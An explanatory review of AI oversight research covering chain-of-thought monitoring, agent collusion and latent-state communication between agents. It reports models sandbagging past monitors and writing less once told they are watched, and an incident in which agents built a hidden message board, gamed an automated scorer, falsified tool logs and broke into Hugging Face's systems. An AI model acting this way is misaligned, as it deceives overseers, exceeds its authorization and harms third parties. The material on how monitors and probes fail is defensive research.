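OpenAI gave its monitors the chain of thought, the actions and outputs, or everything. In general, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that couldn't, and they improved as the reasoning got longer. Astra's reasoning was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and left out the evidence. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

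Astra's actions, however, revealed more than Sol's. Sometimes this was because Astra was more open in its final answers about using a hint. In a test where both models smuggled out confidential figures, Astra did so more conspicuously. OpenAI notes that this reflects worse concealment rather than better intentions.

OpenAI let the models behave normally in these tests. In others, it instructed them to misbehave and watched for signs of evasion. Learning that a monitor would read its reasoning made Astra write less and lowered the monitor's success rate, even though nobody had told Astra to hide anything. Monitors that could also see its actions still caught every attack in that test, and in a separate sabotage test they missed almost nothing when OpenAI tuned them to be highly suspicious. The system that decides when to alert the security team was less reliable.

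Monitors did worst on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also sees actions, caught almost none from either model. On programming tasks with the same instructions, the chain-of-thought monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures, and the first layer caught 2.1%. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret.

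This pattern is a problem for the whole method. Deleting files or copying protected data looks bad whoever does it, so watching actions is often enough. But a wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or intended it, so the overseer has to rely on the reasoning. If the bank's deciding agent approves too many doubtful customers, the overseer can't tell from its decisions alone whether it is careless or has some other aim.

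OpenAI got a more reassuring result when it asked Astra to solve hard mathematics problems in secret while doing a programming job. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that Astra couldn't solve them without writing. Astra solved them, but a monitor set to look for stray mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI infers that the danger is largely limited to misconduct simple enough to plan without text.

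*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay from September 2026, disputes this. A revolutionary can keep a useful notebook that the secret police read every night, as long as it contains only innocent details such as train times. Similarly, a model could write out the innocent parts of a long plan and keep the incriminating part in its activations. The objection seems logically sound to me, but it depends on the incriminating part being small. OpenAI's test used mathematics, where every step belongs to the forbidden task, so it doesn't settle the point.

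### Why it is getting worse

OpenAI and its critics disagree about what caused the decline, and the cause affects whether anyone can reverse it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning in training, and it doesn't attribute the model's greater control to its architecture. It found that this control rose along with the ability to work without writing. If general progress is responsible, the next models will be even harder to monitor.

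*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the change but argues that something else must have contributed. By the essay's estimate, the earlier trend would have led to a horizon of five to nine minutes without writing, not 30. Astra's control over its reasoning also grew during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful results, whereas OpenAI had earlier found that such training reduces this control. The essay suggests that newer training data may contain many descriptions of how companies monitor their models. Nobody has tested that explanation on Astra, but if it is right, developers could change the data.

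Pachocki adds a cause that matters particularly for divided systems. Models now mix their reasoning with tool calls and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. A bank that trains its agents to write better handoffs may therefore also shape the private reasoning it hoped to read.

### What legible reasoning costs

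Reasoning in text is slow because a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and each one takes a full pass through the network. Davies and Bearman expect competition to push developers towards designs that avoid this bottleneck. Raschka cites an estimate that even modest looping cuts the computation needed to train a model to a given standard by 6.8% to 18%. A developer who gave up looping to protect monitoring would lose that saving, and might gain little if ordinary growth in model size weakens monitoring in a similar way.

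Monitoring takes computation too, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the amount needed to monitor all of Astra's tool use for outside customers as significant. Keeping the reasoning free from supervision also means hiding it from the public. OpenAI hid the chain of thought in its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to tidy it up. Outsiders have to rely on summaries, and the UK institute found that up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

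In July 2025, about forty researchers, including Pachocki, from the leading companies and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which recommended more research into monitoring and acknowledged that some misbehaviour would escape it. According to TNW (2026), a technology news site, they asked developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

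OpenAI has since promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalizes. It did not state the limit when it released Astra. Pachocki goes further, writing that OpenAI will, on its own if necessary, hold back further scaling, and that he expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing constraint on progress. But OpenAI released Astra after measuring a substantial decline, arguing that Astra behaved better than Sol, and some of the evidence for this came from reading Astra's chain of thought.

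Google DeepMind is preparing for the loss of this method. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), its alignment team expects to rely next on AI control, which means limiting what a model can do and watching what it does, in case it is untrustworthy. Davies and Bearman think each company may hesitate to take on the burden of legible reasoning unless it knows that its rivals will too. They hope common reporting would provide that assurance, although Astra's release makes them think that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough.

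## Collusion and unplanned communication between agents

The bank's compliance officer reads the handoffs between her agents because she assumes they influence one another only through these messages. If the gathering and screening agents could also leave notes in a shared folder, her log might contain every official message and still miss the exchange that decided a case. The agents could also collude in the official messages by using phrases with extra meanings that she wouldn't recognize.

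Agents collude when they coordinate on an aim that their designers or overseers did not intend. Collusion is a particular threat to divided systems because it can disable the checks between the parts. If a reviewing agent colludes with the agent it reviews, its reviews make the log look reassuring but provide no protection.

Copies of one model may coordinate easily. They have the same weights, so they tend to respond to similar situations in similar ways. An agent can therefore guess where a copy would look for a message by considering where it would look itself. If one copy accepts a plan, the others probably will too, much as copies that vote on an answer tend to make the same mistakes. Different instructions and contexts can make copies behave less alike.

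### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Eric Drexler, a researcher who proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks, argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and that developers can choose conditions under which it tends to fail. He makes this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), disputing the assumption of some writers on AI risk that highly capable systems would naturally collude against their overseers. If they did, having one system check another would be pointless.

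Drexler recommends using many systems that differ in their abilities, knowledge and training, with some assigned to find fault with the others' work. Developers should limit communication between the systems and avoid giving them a long shared history, because repeated dealings let colluders build trust and punish defectors. Drexler also favours tasks that end with a single answer over long-running roles. Under these conditions, many different systems would have to cooperate to deceive people, with little chance to negotiate, and a single critic can expose the plot.

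Diversity among reviewers can make them much more likely to catch a harmful plan. Suppose ten reviewers check such a plan, and each has a 30% chance of exposing it. The plan gets past all ten about 3% of the time ($0.7^{10}$) if they decide independently, but 70% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike.

Drexler's claim is about what developers can arrange, so a case of collusion refutes it only if his conditions held. Most of those conditions did not hold in the largest known case.

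### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI going through its records.

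OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and its own isolated virtual computer. But the agents installed software from a shared service that wasn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. An agent stuck on an impossible task used that service to leave a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the resulting message board. About 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

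The agents' tasks differed, but they all expected the same kind of automated scorer to judge them, so one way of fooling it would help them all. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did nothing to improve their scores.

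Agents were more likely to use the board when working on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These were 198 of the test's 898 tasks but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

The agents on the board divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' own tasks but inform the group. This division of labour let the group reach results that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents still got in each other's way or ignored requests to pause.

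Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One stopped because it wasn't authorized to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It had treated a message from a peer as permission, a weakness that Reid and colleagues warn about in ordinary agent teams. Others refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off, over 90% quickly joined in.

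Drexler's conditions were mostly absent. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model from the same developer, which added little diversity. The agents had separate tasks and separate virtual computers, but this did not stop them from communicating. They could post freely for days on a board that preserved a shared history, and no agent had the job of reporting the others. The incident therefore does not refute his argument, but it shows how easily a developer can lose these conditions without noticing.

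An overseer who finds one unplanned channel should expect others, even after closing the first. Earlier agents had built a similar board during training, and OpenAI erased it in early July when it rebuilt the shared service after an outage. By July 8, agents had a new one. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* counts three further boards on the same service, one of them five hours older than the main board, and at least two places on the open internet where the agents communicated.

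### What investigators could and couldn't reconstruct

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main board. To test whether the transcripts covered the board's activity, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, although most of the transcripts had small gaps.

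The agents' reasoning revealed motives that would have been unclear from their actions alone. When they broke in and searched private datasets for test material, they wrote that they wanted to understand the scorer, though their actions looked like an attempt to steal answers. They also wrote openly about falsifying their records, and in every case the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. Oddly, they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer that read the full transcript would have seen it. That lapse helped the investigation, but a future one might not have the same advantage.

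The records of actions were less dependable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, agents had falsified some of the tool records of what had run. A log written by the environment is supposed to prevent this, but these agents had gained control of part of the software that ran their tools. All the falsified records that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the team could not rule out subtler ones.

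OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified records in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors read a different log. Neither report explains the discrepancy.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read them, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception but are not confident they would have noticed it.

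An overseer who saves everything can therefore still depend on a chain of AI models to read it, and those models may share the tendencies they are supposed to detect. Using a model from another developer would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't make the models' reports easier to check.

### Where the habit came from, and whether monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes this cooperation generalized to settings where the tool was switched off. In rare cases during training, an agent left a note in shared infrastructure, often as a reminder to itself, and another agent found it and inferred that other agents were present. Training then rewarded some of the resulting collaboration. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication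 stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

If OpenAI is right, training agents to work well together may also make them look for partners where they shouldn't, which is a problem for anyone who builds divided systems. The explanation fits the history, but OpenAI has not reported testing whether the behavior disappears without the multi-agent training. It now plans to train models to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources.

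OpenAI had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. It says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already used the incident to make its monitor better at recognizing this kind of behaviour before it made this claim, so catching this incident is an easier test for the monitor.

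An alert also helps only if people act on it. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical reply to the company's report, argues that the warning signs in training were not well hidden. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them. It now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

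These agents were not supposed to communicate at all, so the incident tests isolation, not a pipeline like the bank's. Agents in such a pipeline have to exchange messages, so a message alone is no warning sign, and an overseer has to distinguish collusion from ordinary teamwork.

### Measuring collusion by its results

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, first released in February 2026) tries to make that distinction by measuring what agents do as well as what they write. It gives a team of agents a shared task with a known scoring rule, such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients. The agents discuss the task for several rounds, and then each makes its choices.

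Let $x$ be the whole set of choices and $F(x)$ the team's score. The team's regret is the score it lost compared with the best possible choices $x^*$:

$$\text{team regret} = F(x^*) - F(x)$$

The scoring rule also credits each agent $i$ with a share $r_i(x)$. An agent's own regret is the extra credit it could have gained by changing its choice while everyone else's stayed the same:

$$\delta_i(x) = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x)$$

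Here $x_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' choices. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus that of its members. If two suspected colluders have regrets of 1 and 3, and three other agents have regrets of 4, 5 and 6, the advantage is $5 - 2 = 3$, which means the suspects ended up closer to their best available outcomes, on average, than the others did.

Agents may gain an advantage from luck or from a better position in the task, so Nakamura and colleagues compare it with the advantage in a control condition. In their main experiment, two agents with ordinary cooperative instructions get a private channel, while in the control all agents use the public one. In a third condition, the two agents also get instructions to maximize their joint reward. A language model rates the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

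| Change from the control condition | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel, even if nobody asks them to. The count in the table only weakly supports this. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more of the 19 would show a gain about a third of the time. The result with instructions to favour the pair is harder to explain by chance, which would produce 15 or more gains only about 1% of the time.

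It's also debatable whether all of this is collusion. In one private message given as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplicating work. A manager would probably welcome that. The pair also has an extra channel for planning, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication.

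Nakamura and colleagues' more useful finding is that agents' messages often don't match their actions. Across models, the conversation ratings had a weak, slightly negative correlation with the coalition's advantage. Some agents gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious. Others wrote plans to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would miss the first group and flag the second.

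A coalition's power also depends on who is in it. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of departments. At the bank, an orchestrator would be in a similar position, so it deserves closer monitoring than a subagent. When colluders tried to persuade the other agents, presenting a poor choice as helpful advice worked most consistently, while claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired.

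Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records, instead of accepting them from a message, both significantly reduced collusion. The bank could check claims this way even if it didn't know which agents to suspect. The regret measure is harder to apply there because it requires knowing who belongs to the coalition and what the best decision would have been. The bank is unlikely to know the best decision for every customer file, since it would then have little need for the agents.

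### Looking for collusion in activations

If colluding agents can hide their intentions in innocent-looking text, an overseer with access to the models could look at their activations instead. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, first released in April 2026) tests this with a benchmark called NARCBench. In its basic version, four agents discuss a case and vote between two options. In half of the runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. This version has 50 cases in 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law.

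The researchers trained a probe to separate colluders from honest agents. It finds a direction $d$ in the activations along which the two groups differ, and gives agent $j$ the score $s_j = z_j \cdot d$, where $z_j$ is a list of the agent's activations. They then tried several ways of combining the four scores into one. The simplest takes the highest score. Another ranks the scores from highest to lowest and compares the top two with the bottom two:

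$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{[1]} + s_{[2]}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{[3]} + s_{[4]})$$

This second rule suits the benchmark because exactly two agents collude, a number that a real overseer wouldn't know.

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All four models tested reached 1.00 on the committee votes. The probes also worked without further training on a blackjack game in which one player signalled the card count to another through table talk, with the best method on each model reaching 0.99 to 1.00. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 collusive runs, even with examples to learn from.

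A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on six kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news stories. On one of the models, Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs when they set the threshold so that 1% of honest runs would raise an alarm.

The probes did even worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In a task where pairs of agents approved each other's work without being able to check it properly, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five methods were no better than guessing. Only 2 of the 229 suspect rounds contained written reasoning about colluding. Rose and colleagues note that some of those agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded.

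### What the probes were measuring

In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, without detecting what the agent decided to do. In November, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

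A probe trained using the NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46, slightly below chance). A second published method flags agents whose activations drift from normal. In Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction, it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

They then trained a stronger probe with refusers among its innocent examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra note saying that they had declined, and the probe could have been detecting that note instead. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80 with two other models and on a code-review task.

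To find out whether the activations contain the decision as well, they gave agents identical prompts that left the choice to them, and trained another probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. That probe can't rely on the instruction, because everyone received it:

| | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, full context (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
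| Colluders against refusers, instruction removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice, joiners against refusers (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, with 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

Probes can detect some trace of the decision, but the best one misses more than half of the attempts. The 45% comes from the best of several versions, and more training examples didn't help. Removing text from the context also gives a probe unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the drop in the second row.

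Mohsin and Rahman found two other reasons for caution about published scores. NARCBench scores its committee runs after the vote, when the outcome is visible. At that point, a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.99, but it detects nothing before the vote. Comparisons with monitors that read text can also mislead. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote, so the transcript contained little evidence for any text monitor to find.

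In another test, they trained the collusive aim into some agents' weights, so no prompt mentioned it. Both probes still ranked these agents well above honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.93. But with the alarm thresholds from the earlier tests, the free-choice probe flagged only 14% of the collusive runs. The other probe flagged all of them, along with 21% to 28% of the honest runs.

A probe that detects instructions is still useful when the overseer can't see them, for instance if a web page has inserted an instruction into the gathering agent's context. It would have been imprecise in the Hugging Face incident, where agents on the board received requests to join the attack. A probe that responds to such requests might have flagged agents that read them but didn't join. The experiments also don't show how well probes work against agents that try to avoid them. When Mohsin and Rahman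 warned their agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but none of the agents had trained against the probe.

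## Agents that exchange internal states instead of text

In latent communication, one agent passes its internal numerical states directly to another instead of sending text, much as some experimental models reason in internal states without writing anything down. Developers are interested because messages are slow to write and summaries can leave facts out. But the compliance officer then has no messages to read, whereas agents that collude through text at least leave messages the officer can read, even if the messages contain hidden meanings.

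### How one agent attends to another's cache

When a transformer reads a token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for it, called a key and a value. Later tokens use the key to judge whether the token is relevant, and the value is what they take from it. A later token computes a third list, the query $q$, and compares it with every key. An attention head then returns

$$\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

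Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and tokens whose keys match the query best get the most weight.

The model saves the keys and values in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The attention formula works the same way whichever agent filled the cache, so if two agents run on the same weights, software can place the first agent's cache in front of the second's. The second agent can attend to tokens that only the first has processed.

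Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this in a system called LatentMAS, which needs no extra training:

1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache.
2. It adds up to 80 "latent thoughts" by feeding its last layer's numbers back in as input, after a fixed matrix has converted them to the right format. Each one adds keys and values to the cache.
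3. Software passes the whole cache, from every layer, to the next agent, which continues in the same way.
4. Only the last agent writes text.

Zou and colleagues prove that an agent given an earlier agent's cache produces the same output as if it had received that agent's inputs and latent thoughts directly. The transfer therefore loses nothing, but it also gives the second agent everything the first one read. In effect, the agents share one growing context, and moving to the next agent mostly means changing the instructions.

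### What the messages contain and how large they are

The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes three main things that agents can send. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's input. The early system CIPHER sends a blend of the embeddings of all the tokens the model was considering, weighted by their probabilities, so the receiver also learns about the alternatives. A hidden state is a token's residual stream after a given layer, and it reflects the surrounding context. A key-value cache contains entries from every layer and lets the receiver look back at each earlier token.

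Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, has 36 layers. Each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers in each, so the cache holds $36 \times 8 \times 2 \times 128 = 73{,}728$ numbers per token. At two bytes per number that is 147,456 bytes, or the 144 KiB reported by Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*. An embedding or hidden state has 4,096 numbers. For 300 tokens, about the length of a short summary, the sizes are:

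| What the agent sends | Numbers per token | Size for 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text, as token numbers of 4 bytes each | 1 | 1.2 kB |
| Embeddings, or hidden states from one layer | 4,096 | 2.5 MB |
| Key-value cache from all layers | 73,728 | 44 MB |

Liu estimates that choosing one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. But the sender may not fill that capacity with anything the receiver uses.

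LatentMAS messages are larger still because they cover everything the sender has read. If the bank's gathering agent had read 40,000 tokens about the furniture importer, its cache would be about 5.9 GB.

### The reported gains

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. They compared it with a single model and with a team that had the same roles but communicated in text. In the sequential version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. In the hierarchical version, a summarizer combines the work of several specialists.

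| LatentMAS, on average | Sequential | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain over a single model | 14.6% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy gain over the text team | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Reduction in tokens compared with the text team | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Speed compared with the text team | 4 times | 4.3 times |

The gain in speed over text is much more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Across the 24 sequential comparisons with Qwen3 models in the paper's tables, the average accuracy advantage over the text team is only about 1.5 percentage points, and the text team does better in four of them.

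Researchers report larger gains from later systems on tasks where agents hold different information. Rossi and colleagues gave three agents different Wikipedia articles and had a fourth answer questions that drew on all of them, such as the highest elevation in each of the five largest US states. Full caches took up so much of Qwen3-8B's context that it had no room to answer, so their method, CacheBack, sends the receiver's question to each sender, uses attention from the question to score the sender's tokens, and passes on only the most relevant ones. When it kept a quarter of the tokens, accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 40.7% for written reports, and the median time fell from 612 to 192 seconds. The test had only 50 questions, so the accuracy gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 28 points.

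Agents built on different models can't share caches directly, because the numbers in a cache mean different things in different models. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an adapter to translate one model's cache into another's. In their hardest test, two agents each read one of the documents needed to answer a question before the question was asked. A third agent then answered 56.0% of the questions exactly right from their translated caches, compared with 23.8% when it received the documents as text.

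That gap probably isn't all due to the caches. A single copy of the answering model scored 35.9% when given the question and all the documents as text, which is higher than the text team scored with the same evidence. Chen and colleagues had also trained the adapter on this task, which may have taught the receiver to answer in the expected form.

### Testing whether the content matters

A team can beat a single model because its messages are informative, or because of its role instructions or the extra computation. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, August 2026) separated these causes by changing the cache just before the receiver used it. Sometimes the receiver got the right cache, and sometimes one from a different question. Both caches are equally well formed, so any difference in accuracy must come from having the right content. The paper also tested caches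 filled with zeros or random numbers.

They first made the receiver depend on the sender. The sender read four made-up facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which of four names went with a given word. Guessing would score 25%. These are the results for three released systems, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver, averaged over three runs of 500 questions:

| System | Right cache | Cache with irrelevant facts | Another question's cache |
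|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, which sends every layer | 100% | 24.3% | 11.1% |
| KVComm, which here sends 11 of 36 layers | 31.6% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| C2C, which translates another model's cache | 23.0% | 21.3% | 22.7% |

LatentMAS transmits the facts perfectly. When the receiver gets another question's cache, it does worse than guessing because it uses the wrong facts, which about 64% of its answers matched. KVComm transmits a little of the information, and Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the facts through C2C. They tested one released configuration of each method, so other versions of C2C and KVComm might do better.

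Cheng and colleagues then ran LatentMAS on standard benchmarks, where the receiver is given the question itself. Using the right cache now made almost no difference. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% with either cache. On science questions it scored 96.6% with the right cache and 97.0% with the wrong one, and on medical questions 75.2% and 74.8%. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the medical score by 14.7 points. The receiver therefore needed a well-formed cache, but the cache didn't have to be about the same question.

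Across seven comparisons with Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues' audit ruled out a content effect larger than 2.8 points. They took that limit from the gain over text that Zou and colleagues claim. The limit is loose, because the tabulated gains average about 1.5 points, but in four of the comparisons the 90% interval excludes a benefit of even 1 point. The one clear benefit was 1.5 points, for the smallest model on school mathematics. With a model from another developer, Mistral, they found no benefit but couldn't rule out one larger than 2.8 points.

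Chen and colleagues found a compatible result with a different kind of test. They passed a cache between two copies of Qwen3-4B and zeroed all but 10 of its 288 parts. When the receiver was given the question, accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 91.7% to 88.3%. Without the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts intact.

Latent messages may help more on harder problems. In a similar audit, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found that LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics by 15 points. When the message was replaced with one from another question, 8.3 of those points remained, so the right content added the other 6.7. With the 8-billion-weight model, most of the gain remained after the swap. Cheng and colleagues' benchmarks also left out programming, where LatentMAS had some of its largest reported gains. But when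 *LatentLens* (2026) reproduced the system on seven benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 72.9% with the latent channel and 79.2% with the same team structure but no latent channel, and LatentMAS produced many more unusable programs.

So the accuracy gains on standard benchmarks are a poor reason to give up readable messages. The case for exchanging internal states is better when one agent holds information that another needs, but text can work there too. When Cheng and colleagues put the made-up facts directly in the receiver's prompt, Qwen3-8B also answered every question correctly. They ran this test only to check that the task was solvable, and copying four short facts is much easier than summarizing a long file.

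### What the officer can no longer see

If the bank switched to LatentMAS, its agents would still be separate in some useful ways. The officer could pause the deciding agent, restrict the gathering agent's tools and log its searches. She could also save the cache and give the deciding agent another customer's cache to see whether the decision changed.

But her log would now contain several gigabytes of numbers instead of a one-page summary. The third director would no longer disappear from the handoff, because the cache covers everything the gathering agent read, but she couldn't tell from reading the cache whether the deciding agent had considered him. She also couldn't edit a date of birth in the message and rerun the decision. She would have to correct the source document and start again from the gathering agent. The boundary between agents would be about as hard to read as a boundary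 between two layers of one network.

Sharing caches also weakens the bank's control over who sees what. A written handoff can omit a customer's home address, but a full cache includes traces of every document and instruction the sender read. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to recover private inputs from LatentMAS caches. The attack succeeded 87.1% of the time on one privacy benchmark with four agents running on Qwen3-4B.

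### Attempts to restore a readable record

Liu describes a hybrid approach in which agents use text for final answers and justifications and latent messages for the steps between. This keeps much of the speed, but the officer would look for an error in the intermediate steps, which are latent. The last agent might also have composed the final justification afterwards.

CacheBack suggests a better hybrid, although Rossi and colleagues developed it for efficiency. Most of what it sends represents tokens from the source documents. The sender could transmit these as ordinary token numbers, making the message about 75 times smaller, and the receiver could rebuild their embeddings exactly. The officer could then read the tokens as excerpts from the sources. Only the 40 latent thoughts from each sender would remain unreadable, and the bank could swap those between customers to test whether they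 matter.

Another option is to translate the states. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that turns latent thoughts into text, but the next agent works from the cache, not the translation. The officer would need a way to check that the translation matches the cache, and tools that describe activations inside a single network need the same kind of check.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, use a small reader that answers specific questions about a cache instead of producing an open-ended translation. Software then compares the answers with what the sender has publicly stated. If the gathering agent announced that it had found two directors but the reader found three in its cache, the software would raise an alarm. In tests with made-up facts and Qwen3-4B, the reader answered 99.5% of factual questions correctly. With the threshold set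 to flag 5% of honest messages, the method caught 93.1% of swapped ones. At those rates, if 10 of the bank's 1,000 handoffs were swapped, the officer would catch about nine and investigate about 50 false alarms.

A simpler probe caught 97.9% at the same threshold, though it answered fewer factual questions correctly. Like a form with fixed fields, both methods depend on someone knowing what to ask. Wang and colleagues also found that their reader is unreliable against deliberate tampering, so a bank would need to protect the cache separately.

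LCGuard limits what a cache may carry. It passes the cache through a filter before sending it, and trains the filter against a decoder that tries to recover the private inputs. If $L_{\text{task}}$ is the team's error on its task and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the decoder's error, the filter learns to make

$$L_{\text{task}} - \beta L_{\text{rec}}$$

small, while the decoder learns to make $L_{\text{rec}}$ small. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on privacy. On the same benchmark, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 21.6%. The task score hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.71, but a separate helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

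The result depends on the decoders that Asif and colleagues tried, and a stronger one might recover more. The filter may also hinder the officer's checks, because it is trained to make chosen information hard to recover from the cache. If that includes something she needs to check, her reader could fail for the same reason as the attacker's.

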